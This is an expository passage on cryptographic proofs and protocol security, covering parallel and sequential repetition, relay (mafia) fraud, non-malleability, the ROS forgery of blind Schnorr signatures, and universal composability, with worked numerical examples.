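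Haitner shows that the modified protocol's error falls exponentially, but slowly. If the original m-round argument has error 1 − ε, k runs have an error of about (1 − ε)^(εk/m⁴), ignoring constant factors. *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021) improves this to (1 − ε)^(k/m). For a ten-round argument with error 1/2, reducing the error to 2⁻⁴⁰ takes about 800,000 runs under the older bound and 400 under the newer one. It would take 40 at the ideal rate, but this method can't avoid losing a factor of m in general. No other known method works for every argument without adding rounds.

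### Accepting when most runs succeed

Requiring every run to succeed is impractical if an honest prover sometimes fails. If it passes each run with probability 0.9, it passes 100 runs in a row only about once in 38,000 attempts. The verifier can instead accept if at least t of the k runs succeed. With t = 75 and k = 100, the honest prover fails about four times in a million. A cheating prover that guesses independently in each run, and wins each with probability 1/2, passes about three times in ten million.

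A prover that can link its runs could do much better than this in a protocol like DD2. Håstad et al. and Haitner extend their theorems to threshold rules, showing that even a prover that coordinates its answers gains little once there are enough runs. *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments* (2026) studies the same kind of rule for provers with quantum computers, and compares their chance of success with the chance of getting at least t successes in k independent attempts.

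Quantum provers need separate theorems because L has to rewind P\*, and measuring a quantum computer's state can change it. *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* (2025) covers public-coin and three-message protocols. It also notes that earlier work had not settled, even for classical provers, which longer private-coin arguments benefit from parallel repetition and how quickly their error falls.

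### One run after another

Sequential repetition lowers the error exponentially for both proofs and arguments, provided the verifier keeps no secret between runs. Suppose one run has error 3/4 and P\* wins ten sequential runs with probability 1/10. That probability is the product of P\*'s chances of winning each run given that it won all the earlier ones. Since 0.79 to the tenth power is slightly less than 1/10, at least one of those ten chances must be 0.79 or more, which exceeds 3/4.

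Suppose it is the factor for run 7. L plays the verifier itself for the first six runs, starting again whenever P\* loses one, until P\* has won all six. It then lets P\* play run 7 against V and wins with probability at least 0.79, which is impossible because the soundness error is 3/4. L never has to change a verifier in the middle of V's run, which is the step that failed in the parallel proof.

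The prover can't do this swap when the runs are sequential. In run 1 of DD2, it must send its ciphertext before run 2 begins, so B₂ doesn't exist yet. In run 2, it can send B₁, which it knows how to open, but knowing b₁ gives it no information about b₂.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) relies on sequential repetition in a protocol for checking an AI system's conclusions about confidential data. Whether a conclusion is correct may depend on outside answers, such as a physician's judgment of someone's medical records. The protocol requires whoever gives an answer to sign it. The AI system then proves that it has data and signed answers that support its conclusion, without revealing the data or the answers.

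One session has soundness error 3/4 plus a negligible amount, so the verifier runs λ sessions in a row, where λ is the security parameter, and accepts only if all of them succeed. To prove this sound, Chiesa and colleagues run an extractor after each session, starting from the state the prover was in when that session began. Given what happened earlier, each session is an ordinary run of the one-session protocol. The chance that the verifier accepts every session and no extraction succeeds is therefore at most

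(3/4 + negligible)^λ.

If extraction succeeds although the conclusion is false, the extracted record must contain a signature on an answer that nobody gave. The prover would have had to forge that signature, which happens with negligible probability.

For λ = 128, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁶. One session takes three rounds, and 128 sessions in sequence take 257, because the verifier can combine its last message in each session with its first message in the next.

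The extra rounds also protect the prover's privacy, which parallel repetition can destroy. The simulator for the public-coin graph protocol needs about 80 tries for 40 sequential rounds, but about 2⁴⁰ for 40 parallel ones, because it must guess all the coins at once. In Chiesa and colleagues' protocol, the zero-knowledge errors of the sessions add up to at most λ × 2⁻λ.

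## Can a prover cheat by passing messages between sessions?

A chess beginner who plays two grandmasters at once can be sure of winning one game or drawing both. The beginner takes White against one and Black against the other and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. In *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (1991), Bengio, Brassard and colleagues compare this trick to a fraud in which a cheating prover answers one verifier with messages from somebody else's session.

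Whether relaying does any harm depends on the claim. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic, can't tell them apart itself, and forwards the verifier's questions to a helper that can. The verifier ends up believing something true, because no helper could tell the graphs apart if they were isomorphic. An argument also requires that no helper hold a secret on which its soundness depends. For example, a prover that could forward the verifier's messages in DD2 to the owner of the decryption key would win every run.

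Other claims are about the speaker, such as "I am Alice", "I know the secret key" or "I did this work myself". Relaying defeats a protocol for these claims because the answers are genuine but come from someone else. For example, a firm hired to run a long computation can pass the job to a cheaper firm and forward its proof. The proof shows that the result is correct, which may be all the customer wants, but not who did the work.

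### The mafia fraud

In the 1980s Fiat and Shamir designed an identification protocol for passports and credit cards, in which a card proves that it knows a secret without revealing it. Shamir told the New York Times that he could visit a Mafia-owned store a million times and its owners still couldn't impersonate him. In 1987 Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio responded with an attack they called the mafia fraud, in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*.

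Alice is paying at a restaurant owned by Bob. Carol, Bob's accomplice, is at a jeweller's shop run by Dave, and her fake card has a secret radio link to Bob's payment terminal. Alice and Dave are honest. Each round goes like this:

1. Alice's card sends its opening message to Bob's terminal. Bob radios it to Carol, whose card sends it to Dave.
2. Dave's terminal picks a random challenge. Carol radios it to Bob, whose terminal puts it to Alice's card as its own.
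3. Alice's card answers correctly, and the answer travels back to Dave the same way.

Dave sells Carol a diamond and charges it to Alice. More rounds don't help him, because Carol never has to guess.

Shamir was right that Bob learns nothing he can use later. The fraud works only while Alice's card is answering, and the recorded answers are useless once she leaves. The fraud doesn't violate knowledge soundness either. An extractor that rewinds everything on the prover's side of Dave's session would recover the secret, because Alice's card is part of that side. The theorem guarantees that someone on that side knows the secret, but Dave wrongly assumes that it is the person in front of him.

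### Altering a hidden message

A cheat can often do more by altering messages than by copying them unchanged, as in the mafia fraud. Dwork and Naor, in *Non-Malleability*, give the example of a coin flip between Alice and Bob. Each encrypts a random bit under a judge's public key, and the judge decrypts both and announces their exclusive-or. If either bit is random and independent of the other, the result is a fair coin.

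Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme hides each bit, but Bob can still control the result. In a small example, the judge publishes 77 and keeps its factors, 7 and 11, secret. An encryption of 0 is the square of a random number modulo 77, and an encryption of 1 is the negative of such a square. To decrypt, the judge divides by 7 and reads a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 as 0, and a remainder of 3, 5 or 6 as 1.

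Suppose Alice encrypts 0 by squaring 9, which gives 81, or 4 modulo 77. Bob multiplies her ciphertext by −9, which is the negative of a square, and gets −36, or 41. The judge divides 41 by 7, finds a remainder of 6, and reads Bob's bit as 1. If Alice had encrypted 1 as 73, Bob's ciphertext would have been 36, which the judge reads as 0. Bob's bit is always the opposite of Alice's, so the result is always 1, though he never learns either bit.

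An encryption scheme is non-malleable if nobody who sees a ciphertext can efficiently produce a different one whose content is related to the first's in any way that can be checked efficiently. *Non-Malleable Cryptography* (Dolev, Dwork and Naor, 1991) introduced this requirement for encryption, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs of knowledge. The definition doesn't cover exact copies, because nobody can stop a cheat from repeating a ciphertext, so a protocol has to deal with them in some other way.

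Dolev and colleagues had contract bidding in mind as one application. Many commitment schemes use a group, a set of elements that one can add together. The notation xG means the element G added to itself x times. In a suitable group, it is easy to compute xG from x but hard to find x from xG. A bidder can commit to a bid b by sending bG + rQ, where r is a random number and Q is a second fixed element. A rival subtracts G and submits the result, which is a commitment to b − 1. The rival can't open it yet, but when the first bidder reveals b and r, the rival reveals b − 1 and r and wins by one dollar.

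A natural fix is to make every bidder also prove knowledge of the committed bid. Dwork and Naor warn that this may not solve the problem, because a cheat may be able to alter the proof too.

### Learning from other people's proofs

A proof that Schnorr designed shows how a cheat can alter a proof of knowledge. The prover has a secret x and a public element X = xG:

1. The prover picks a random r and sends R = rG.
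2. The verifier sends a random challenge c.
3. The prover sends s = r + cx, and the verifier checks that sG = R + cX.

The prover can turn this into a single message by computing c itself as a hash of R. If x = 7, r = 20 and c = 5, then s = 55. Anyone who sees this proof can claim to know the secret behind X + 3G by sending the same R with s = 55 + 3 × 5 = 70. This passes the check, since 20 + 5 × 10 = 70, even though the cheat doesn't know that the new secret is 10. If the prover hashes X along with R, changing the element changes the challenge, and the altered proof fails.

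The hash removes the conversation, so anybody who sees such a proof can pass it on. Ordinary soundness survives this as long as the proofs in circulation are honest proofs of true statements, because a lone prover that already knew the witnesses could have produced them all. Knowledge soundness fails as soon as someone copies a proof. Two stronger properties cover cheats that have seen other proofs:

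| Property | What the cheat may see first | What the cheat still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Only the public setup | Prove a false statement |
| Simulation soundness | Simulated proofs of any statements it picks, true or false | Prove a false statement, except by copying |
| Knowledge soundness | Only the public setup | Prove a statement without having a witness |
| Simulation extractability | Simulated proofs of any statements it picks, true or false | Prove a statement without having a witness, except by copying |

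Simulated proofs appear only in security proofs. In an encryption scheme by Naor and Yung, the sender encrypts a message twice, under two keys, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. To show that the scheme hides the message, the security proof changes only one of the ciphertexts. The attached statement is now false, so only a simulator can prove it. Meanwhile, the attacker may send the receiver its own ciphertexts and see how the receiver decrypts them. If one false proof helped the attacker make another, the receiver could decrypt a mismatched pair, and the security proof would fail.

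Sahai defined simulation soundness in 1999 and used it to repair this scheme. His construction handled only a fixed number of simulated proofs and needed a shared random string whose length grew with the square of that number. De Santis, Di Crescenzo and colleagues, in *Robust Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge*, removed the limit and made the string's length depend only on the security parameter. Their scheme also has what is now called simulation extractability, which means that even after a cheating prover has seen any number of simulated proofs, one can extract a witness from any new proof it gets accepted.

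In their strongest version, the simulator uses the same random string as the honest provers, together with some secret information about it. De Santis and colleagues show that for hard problems, this is possible only with arguments, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find the secret information and use it to simulate proofs of false statements.

Faust, Kohlweiss and colleagues show that when a hash function supplies the coins of a public-coin protocol, the result is simulation-sound and has a weak form of simulation extractability, under mild conditions and with almost no overhead. Their proof treats the hash function as an ideal random function. The result applies only to correctly designed protocols, so it doesn't cover those that leave the statement out of the hash.

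### Labels, names and clocks

A session identifier is a label that no two sessions share. The two parties often build it from random strings that each picks at the start, and they include it in whatever they sign, hash or commit to. This stops the attack on the public-key protocol in which a prover used one session to get a signature it needed in another, because the verifier would now sign the random string together with the wrong session's label. Universal composability, a framework that covers all the attacks in this section, gives every session such a label.

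Session identifiers don't stop the mafia fraud. Bob can forward Dave's random string to Alice's card as his own, and Alice's string to Dave, so both sessions get the same label. Many people suggested that Alice and the verifier should identify themselves to each other, but Bengio and colleagues point out that Bob and Carol can still forward the challenges and answers, even if Alice correctly learns that she is dealing with Bob.

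The answer has to include the verifier's name. If Alice's card signs the challenge together with the name of the verifier it is meant to answer, Dave receives an answer meant for Bob and rejects it. *Fast and Secure Immunization Against Adaptive Man-in-the-Middle Impersonation*, by Cramer and Damgård, gives an efficient way to protect a whole class of identification protocols against relaying. Including the name works only if the card has the right name for the verifier it is answering. If Bob's terminal claims to be the jeweller and Alice doesn't notice, her card produces the answer Carol needs.

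Dolev, Dwork and Naor wanted to protect messages even when users know nothing about who else is on the system. In their encryption scheme, the receiver publishes n pairs of encryption keys. The sender creates a new signature key for each message, and the n bits of its public key determine which encryption key to use from each pair. The sender encrypts the message under all n chosen keys, proves that the ciphertexts agree, and signs the whole package. A cheater who keeps the sender's public signature key can't sign an altered package, and one who substitutes another has to encrypt a related message under at least one encryption key that the sender didn't use. Both attacks fail, but the cheater can still resend the original package.

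When both parties are in the same place, the verifier can make sure that nobody is relaying messages. Bengio and colleagues suggest putting the card in a Faraday cage, a box that blocks radio signals, until the protocol ends. This protects Dave even if Bob's cage is fake, because Carol's card is inside Dave's cage.

Brands and Chaum proposed distance bounding instead, in which the verifier measures how long each answer takes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so if an answer arrives within 20 nanoseconds of the challenge, whatever produced it is at most three metres away. If the restaurant is a kilometre from the jeweller, relaying adds at least 6.7 microseconds. The method is of little use over the internet, where an ordinary delay of 10 milliseconds leaves time for a relay through a device 1,500 kilometres away.

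Alice may also take part in the fraud. She answers the challenges by radio while Carol crosses a border under her name, which Bengio and colleagues call the terrorist fraud. Including names in the answers doesn't help, because Alice's card will use whatever name Carol tells it. Brands and Chaum left this problem open, and Bussard and Bagga (2004), in *Distance-bounding proof of knowledge protocols to avoid terrorist fraud attacks*, describe an extension of their scheme that is meant to prevent it. Timing the answers or using a cage doesn't stop Alice from lending Carol the card itself. Desmedt and colleagues note that she might do this for money and an alibi, since she could commit a crime at home while border officials recorded her abroad.

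### Forging a Schnorr blind signature

A cheat can also combine sessions without copying anything. Schnorr's one-message proof becomes a digital signature on a message m if the signer computes c = H(R, m). In the blind version, the signer first sends R. The user computes c and sends the signer a disguised version, and the signer replies with s. The signer learns nothing about m and cannot later link the signature to the session that produced it. This is useful for electronic cash, where a bank signs coins it cannot trace.

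The security requirement is one-more unforgeability, which means a user who completes ℓ signing sessions can't produce valid signatures on ℓ + 1 different messages. In 2020 Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues showed in *On the (in)security of ROS* how to forge the extra signature once the user can hold open about as many sessions as the group order p has bits. Here p is the number of elements in the group, and calculations with the secret numbers are modulo p. For a typical elliptic curve, p has 256 bits.

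For example, three sessions are enough for the attack when p = 7. The signer's secret key is 3, and the random numbers used to compute R₁, R₂ and R₃ are 1, 2 and 4. The attacker knows none of these four numbers.

1. The attacker opens three sessions and receives R₁, R₂ and R₃, but doesn't answer yet.
2. For each session it picks two messages and hashes each with that session's R. This gives two possible challenges per session.
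3. It gives each session a multiplier, chosen so that switching from the first challenge to the second adds 1, 2 or 4 to the weighted total of the challenges. In session 2, for example, the challenges are 1 and 5, and the multiplier is 4, because 4 × (5 − 1) = 16, which is 2 modulo 7.
4. With the first challenge in every session, the total is 2 + 4 + 30 = 36, which is 1 modulo 7. The attacker computes R\* = R₁ + 4R₂ + 5R₃ + X, where the X makes up for this leftover 1. It then hashes R\* with the message it wants to forge. Suppose the hash is 5.
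5. Since 5 = 1 + 4, it sends the second challenge in sessions 1 and 3, and the first in session 2.
6. It combines the signer's replies with the same multipliers: 3 + 4 × 5 + 5 × 2 = 33, which is 5 modulo 7. This is the s that completes the forged signature.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First challenge | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Second challenge | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 4 | 5 |
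| Switching adds | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Challenge sent | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Signer's reply | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The forgery passes the usual check because R\* is 4G, and 4 + 5 × 3 = 19, which is also 5 modulo 7. The attacker has four signatures from three sessions. With 256 sessions, the switches add 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2²⁵⁵, so the attacker can reach any 256-bit hash.

Each session looks honest to the signer because every challenge is the hash of a message. A session identifier can't help, since the finished signature must not contain anything that links it to the session that produced it.

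Benhamouda and colleagues' program forges a signature over a 256-bit curve in a few seconds, given 256 open sessions. With fewer sessions, the attacker can combine the method with an older one by David Wagner, at the price of more computing:

| Open sessions | Approximate work |
|---|---|
| 197 | 2²⁰ steps |
| 128 | 2³² steps |
| 16 | 2⁵⁵ steps |

Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) have since reduced the number of sessions needed for a fast attack to about 0.725 times the number of bits, and they forged a signature in seconds with 192 sessions. A public signing service could easily have that many open. Benhamouda and colleagues conclude that blind Schnorr signatures are unsuitable for large deployments.

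This is a forgery against a signer. No verifier accepts a false mathematical statement, because the equation it checks holds and the signer knows the secret key. The verifier is wrong to believe that the signer issued this signature, which is a claim about who is speaking, as in the mafia fraud. The bound of s × e also doesn't apply, because the signer keeps a secret between sessions.

### One signing session at a time

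The attack fails if the signer finishes each session before starting the next. The attacker needs every R to compute R\*, and it needs the hash of R\* before choosing any challenge. In sequential signing, it must send the first challenge before the second R exists.

That rules out only this attack. Later work, which Benhamouda and colleagues cite, proves that blind Schnorr signatures are unforgeable over any polynomial number of sequential sessions. The proof is in the algebraic group model, which assumes that an attacker can produce new group elements only by combining ones it has received. For concurrent sessions, the older proof for the closely related Okamoto–Schnorr signatures requires Qˡ to be much smaller than p, where Q is the number of hashes the attacker computes and l is the number of sessions. With Q = 2⁶⁰ and a 256-bit p, that proof covers at most four sessions.

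Several schemes in which a group of people sign together had the same weakness. In CoSi and the first two-round version of MuSig, one dishonest signer can forge a signature after 256 overlapping sessions with an honest one, which contradicts their published security claims. The designers of FROST, another such scheme, changed its signing procedure in July 2020. Other designs had claimed security only for sequential sessions or a small number of concurrent ones, and the attack shows that those limits are necessary. Benhamouda and colleagues originally listed an anonymous-credential scheme by Baldimtsi and Lysyanskaya as vulnerable too, but added a note in 2024 that the attack does not extend to it.

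Sequential signing is impractical for a service with many users, since one slow user holds up everyone else. Katz, Loss and Rosenberg, in *Boosting the Security of Blind Signature Schemes*, allow concurrent sessions by checking that users follow the protocol. The user prepares N copies of its side of the session and commits to them. The signer picks one copy at random, has the user open all the others, and completes the session with the unopened copy only if the opened ones were prepared correctly. A user who cheats in one copy goes undetected with probability 1/N.

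The signer uses N = 2 in its first session, N = 3 in its second, and so on. Even if users cheat in all of a million sessions, the expected number of successes is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is less than 14. The underlying scheme therefore has to withstand only a small number of dishonest sessions, though 14 is more than the four that the Okamoto–Schnorr proof covers with a 256-bit p.

An earlier method by Pointcheval kept N at 2 but required the signer to permanently stop issuing signatures after catching one cheat, so a single malicious user, or a dropped connection, could shut down the service. In Katz and colleagues' version, the signer keeps working, but its work per session grows in proportion to N. They note that N needs to grow only when the signer catches someone cheating. A malicious user can still make everyone's sessions take more work by getting caught on purpose.

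## What does universal composability guarantee, and what does it cost?

Putting the verifier's name into an answer stops a relay, and hashing the statement into the challenge stops a cheater from altering a proof, but both repairs address attacks that were already known. On an open network, a verifier runs beside protocols that its designer has never seen, and a protocol that withstands copies of itself may still fail there. Canetti and Fischlin point out in *Universally Composable Commitments* that it is easy to find two commitment schemes, each non-malleable among its own copies, such that a receiver in one can produce a commitment in the other to a related value.

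*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) defines security so strictly that a protocol proven secure in a single session stays secure alongside any number of other sessions, of any protocols, in any order. Cryptographers call this property universal composability, or UC.

### Comparing a protocol with a trusted party

The definition builds on an idea of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson: a protocol is secure if running it is as good as giving the job to somebody everyone trusts. The comparison involves four things:

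1. *An ideal party.* This program receives everyone's inputs in private, computes the right outputs and hands them out. Nobody can corrupt it. It may also send certain information to the attacker, and in this way the designer records what the protocol may leak.
2. *The real protocol.* The parties exchange messages, while an adversary reads the traffic, decides when messages arrive, and controls the dishonest parties.
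3. *An environment.* This program stands for everything else in the system, such as other sessions, other protocols and the people who use the results. It chooses the honest parties' inputs, sees their outputs, and can talk to the adversary at any time.
4. *A simulator.* It takes the adversary's place when the ideal party does the job. There is no real traffic in that case, so the simulator has to invent some and show it to the environment.

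At the end the environment outputs a bit, which is its guess about whether it has been dealing with the real protocol or the ideal party. The protocol UC-realises the ideal party if, for every efficient adversary, there is an efficient simulator such that, for every efficient environment, the difference

|Pr[environment outputs 1 | real protocol] − Pr[environment outputs 1 | ideal party]|

is negligible. If some attack worked on the real protocol and had no counterpart against the ideal party, an environment could use it to tell the two apart.

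In an earlier definition, Canetti let the environment and the adversary exchange messages only before and after the session. Protocols that meet that definition stay secure when sessions run one after another, but some natural ones break when two sessions overlap. UC lets the environment and the adversary exchange messages throughout the session, because information may leave a session halfway through, pass through another session, and come back.

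Canetti also shows that it is enough to consider an adversary that just passes messages between the environment and the protocol. The environment can compute the whole attack, so we can treat it as the cheating prover.

### The ideal party for proofs

Write R(x, w) = 1 if w is a witness for the statement x, and R(x, w) = 0 otherwise. Canetti and Fischlin's ideal party for proofs works like this:

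1. The verifier names a statement x and the party that should prove it. The ideal party passes this on to the simulator.
2. The prover sends a statement x′ and a witness w.
3. If x = x′ and R(x, w) = 1, the ideal party tells the verifier "accept". Otherwise it tells the verifier "reject". It shows the simulator the same decision and stops.

If the statement is that two graphs are isomorphic, the witness w is the relabelling of vertices that turns one graph into the other, and the verifier learns nothing about w except that it exists and the prover has it. The attacker also sees whether the verifier accepts, so a protocol that realises this ideal party cannot depend on keeping the verifier's decisions secret.

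Universal composability implies ordinary soundness. For any false statement, the environment can play the cheating prover and output 1 if the verifier accepts. With the ideal party, the verifier never accepts, because a false statement has no witness. The real verifier must therefore accept with at most negligible probability, or the environment could tell the two cases apart.

The simulator has to do more when the statement is true. Suppose the environment secretly picks two isomorphic graphs and the relabelling between them, then runs the honest prover's program itself, using a dishonest prover only to forward the messages. The real verifier accepts, but the ideal party accepts only if it receives the relabelling, which only the simulator can send. The simulator must therefore work out the relabelling from the environment's messages.

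The extractor for the public-coin graph protocol rewinds the prover, but a UC simulator cannot do this. The simulator can only exchange messages with the environment, which represents the rest of the system, and rewinding one session would mean rewinding every other session connected to it. Extraction under UC must therefore be straight-line, meaning without rewinding, and for one-message proofs this requirement is close to simulation extractability.

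### Replacing sessions one at a time

The composition theorem lets a designer write a protocol as if ideal parties existed and put real protocols in their place afterwards. Canetti and Fischlin do this with Manuel Blum's proof that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a route along its edges that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. They assume an ideal party for commitments, which records a bit, tells the receiver that it has done so, and reveals the bit when the sender asks. One copy of the proof goes like this:

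1. The prover relabels the graph at random. It commits to the relabelling and, for each pair of vertices, to whether an edge joins them.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends it.
3. If the coin is 0, the prover opens everything, and the verifier checks that this is the original graph relabelled. If the coin is 1, the prover opens only the edges on the cycle, and the verifier checks that they form one.

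For a graph with n vertices, the parties run n copies of the protocol in parallel. A simulator facing a cheating prover plays the ideal party for commitments, so it sees every bit the prover records. When a coin is 1 and the prover opens a cycle, the simulator reads the unopened relabelling and uses it to translate the cycle back into the original graph, without rewinding the prover. It fails only if the prover guessed all n coins, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

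Let ρ be a protocol that can call an ideal party any number of times, and let π be a protocol that realises that party. If each call in ρ is replaced with a session of π, then for every adversary against the new protocol there is an adversary against ρ such that no efficient environment can tell the two executions apart. So if ρ realises some ideal party, the new protocol realises the same one.

The proof replaces one session at a time. Suppose an environment E distinguishes the all-real system of t sessions of π from the all-ideal one with advantage ε.

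1. Consider a chain of systems. In system number l, ideal parties with simulators handle the first l sessions, and real sessions of π handle the rest. System 0 is all real, and system t is all ideal.
2. The t steps from one end of the chain to the other add up to a difference of ε, so in at least one step E's behaviour changes by ε/t or more.
3. Neighbouring systems differ in a single session. Build a new environment that runs everything else itself, including E, the protocol ρ and the other t − 1 sessions, and connects the remaining session to the outside.
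4. This new environment tells a single session of π from the ideal party with advantage at least ε/t.

If no environment of that size has an advantage above δ, then ε is at most t × δ. The new environment plays the same role as the lone prover that imitated the other verifiers, and the loss is again proportional to the number of sessions.

This argument runs up to t simulators side by side, so none of them may rewind. Their running time stays manageable because, as Canetti shows, each simulator needs at most a fixed polynomial amount of time beyond the adversary's own, and that amount depends only on the protocols.

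The new environment can run the other sessions only if they share no secrets with the one outside, so the theorem requires each session's subroutines to deal only with that session. A verifier that uses one secret key in every session breaks this condition. The designer must then treat all its sessions as one long session and compare it with an ideal party that handles many statements. The toy scheme with 128 reused coins fails this test because its verifier eventually accepts a false statement that the ideal party would reject. The basic theorem also does not cover restarts, because the honest verifier in the model keeps its state and tosses its coins once. Covering them requires a model in which the attacker can restart the verifier.

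### Why two parties need outside help

Canetti and Fischlin prove that a sender and a receiver who have only a channel between them cannot realise the ideal party for commitments. Suppose they could:

1. The environment picks a random bit b and runs the honest sender's program itself, with a dishonest sender forwarding the messages. Later it opens the commitment. In the real protocol, the receiver then outputs b.
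2. For the ideal party to reveal b at that point, the simulator must already have given it b. The simulator can therefore read b from the sender's messages before the opening.
3. Now let an honest sender commit to a random bit, and let a dishonest receiver run a copy of the simulator on the messages it gets. The copy reads the bit.
4. With the ideal party, a receiver learns nothing before the opening and guesses correctly half the time. An environment that compares the receiver's guess with the bit can tell the two cases apart, so the protocol doesn't realise the ideal party.

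The same reasoning applies to proofs. If a simulator can extract the relabelling from a prover's messages, a cheating verifier can run that simulator against an honest prover and extract it too. The verifier then learns the prover's secret, though the ideal party would have given it only one bit. This argument fails only if the simulator has some advantage that a cheating verifier lacks.

This conflict depends on secrecy. If the prover sends its witness, extraction is trivial, and the protocol realises an ideal party that checks the witness and then shows it to everyone. The barrier therefore doesn't apply when the verifier needs only soundness and the prover has nothing to hide.

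The barrier applies to much more than commitments. In *On the Limitations of Universally Composable Two-Party Computation Without Set-Up Assumptions*, Canetti, Kushilevitz and Lindell (2006) work out exactly which tasks remain possible for three classes of deterministic functions: those that give both parties the same output, those that give only one party an output, and those that take input from only one party.

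Outside helpers remove the barrier if most of the parties are honest. When a dishonest party splits its secret into pieces, the simulator sees most of them because it plays all the honest parties. A cheating verifier controls only a minority of the parties, so it sees too few pieces to reconstruct a secret.

Lindell's *Lower Bounds for Concurrent Self Composition* shows that the barrier often remains even when everybody uses the same protocol and the environment can't run strange ones. For many tasks, no protocol without setup stays secure when the same parties run many copies of it concurrently and choose their inputs as they go. The other sessions can replace the environment because their inputs and outputs can carry the attacked session's messages bit by bit.

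For a large class of tasks, Lindell also proves that a protocol secure for m concurrent sessions must exchange at least m bits. To be secure for a billion sessions, a protocol would have to exchange at least 125 megabytes in each one. The class doesn't include every task, and some protocols without setup stay zero-knowledge in any number of concurrent sessions, as long as each party is always the prover or always the verifier.

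### What each way round costs

Every way round the barrier gives the simulator an advantage over a cheat:

| Way round | What the simulator can do that a cheat cannot | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Reference string | Choose the string and keep a trapdoor | Trust in whoever makes the string, and a new string for each session |
| Registered keys | Know the secret keys of dishonest parties | Registration before the first session |
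| Signing cards | See what a dishonest party asks its card to sign | Trust in the maker of the cards |
| Setup shared by all protocols | Use secret keys tied to dishonest parties | An authority that guards a master secret |
| Slow simulator | Compute for longer than any cheat can | Weaker protection for secrets |
| Limited number of sessions | Rewind while no other session is moving | Longer protocols, and a limit fixed in advance |

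A common reference string is a string that everyone can read, drawn from a known distribution. Canetti and Fischlin's simplest commitment scheme uses one. Let G be a generator that stretches a random 128-bit seed into 512 bits that look random, and let the reference string contain a random 512-bit string σ. To commit to 0, the sender picks a seed r and sends G(r). To commit to 1, it sends the exclusive-or of G(r) and σ. It opens the commitment by revealing r.

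A sender could open a commitment both ways only if σ were the exclusive-or of two outputs of G. There are 2²⁵⁶ pairs of seeds and 2⁵¹² possible strings, so this happens with probability at most 2⁻²⁵⁶. But the simulator picks two seeds and sets σ to the exclusive-or of their outputs, so it can send one message and later open it as either bit. The full scheme uses a separate generator for each bit, and each generator has a trapdoor that lets its holder recognise its outputs. The simulator holds these trapdoors, so it can also read a cheating sender's commitments.

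Each part of the reference string can be used to commit to only one bit. The Hamiltonian-cycle proof for a graph with 100 vertices requires commitments to a million bits for the edges alone, which use up 64 megabytes of the string. Canetti and Fischlin's second scheme allows any number of commitments with one short string, but it may require a stronger assumption. *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* (Canetti, Lindell and colleagues, 2002) extends the approach beyond commitments, using a reference string and standard assumptions.

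Whoever makes the string can plant a trapdoor in it, as the simulator does, and then open their own commitments either way, which lets them prove false statements undetected. Canetti, Pass and shelat observe in *Cryptography from Sunspots* that the known security proofs also fail if the string's distribution is even slightly off. This would rule out strings taken from nature, such as measurements of sunspots.

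*Obtaining Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2007), a survey of setup assumptions, describes how far one can relax this requirement. The string needs to be only modestly unpredictable, but it must come from an efficient process that has a short description and is known to the simulator.

Registered keys spread trust across several registration servers. Each party registers a public key, and a cheating party can register one only if the registration service learns the matching secret key or picks the key for it. A party must trust its own server to keep its secret key private, but it needs to trust the other servers only to make sure that the keys they list are properly formed. Parties can also register by giving a classical proof that they know their secret keys, with rewinding in the security proof, as long as no related protocols are running during registration.

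Timing assumptions can replace a trusted reference string. If two parties each send a random string at the same moment, before either sees the other's, the exclusive-or of the two strings can serve as their reference string. The survey describes a protocol that achieves something similar when message delays and the drift between clocks have known limits. These limits have to hold only while the parties are making the string.

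### When other protocols use the same setup

In the original UC model, a reference string belongs to one session. In practice, people would publish one string and let every protocol use it. According to Canetti's survey, all the protocols then known for the reference-string model turned out to be insecure when the string was shared in this way.

Suppose Alice proves a statement to Bob using a public string. Bob can show the conversation to Carol as evidence that the proof took place, because he couldn't have produced it without the string's trapdoor. The ideal party gives Bob nothing he could show Carol. The original definition allows this difference because its simulator picks the string, which the real Bob can't do.

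Canetti, Dodis, Pass and Walfish proposed generalised UC (GUC) in 2007 to handle shared setup. In GUC, the environment can read the common reference string directly, whether it faces the real protocol or the ideal party, so the simulator can't choose the string. The impossibility proof therefore applies again to any setup that gives out only public information.

Their solution adds a little private information. A trusted authority publishes one short string and will give any party a secret key tied to that party's name. Honest parties never need their keys, but the simulator uses the keys of the dishonest parties. Bob could have asked for his own key and used it to invent the conversation himself, so the conversation no longer convinces Carol.

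Hash functions can also serve as shared setup if they are modeled as ideal random functions that every protocol queries. *GUC-Secure Commitments via Random Oracles* (2022) proves that, in a version of this model where some queries are observable, a commitment scheme cannot use only one message to commit and one to open.

### Weaker definitions

Some cryptographers keep the plain channel and relax the definition instead. In *New Notions of Security*, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004) give the attackers and the environment limited access to super-polynomial computing power. The simulator can then extract a secret with a computation that a real cheating verifier couldn't finish.

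This weakens the protection of secrets. The definition now guarantees only that an attacker learns no more than it could have learned from the ideal party by computing for much longer. If a long computation would have revealed the prover's witness anyway, the guarantee gives the prover little protection. The verifier loses less, because a false statement has no witness to find. But it can no longer conclude that the prover knew the witness, since the simulator may have found it by brute force.

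One can also limit the number of concurrent sessions to m, as Lindell did in a 2003 paper. If the protocol has enough messages, each session has a stretch during which no other session sends a message, and the simulator can rewind there. The m-bit lower bound still applies to his class of tasks.

Canetti warns in his survey that any relaxation of universal composability that plain protocols can meet either doesn't guarantee security when run alongside arbitrary protocols or is too weak to guarantee even the usual security of a single session.

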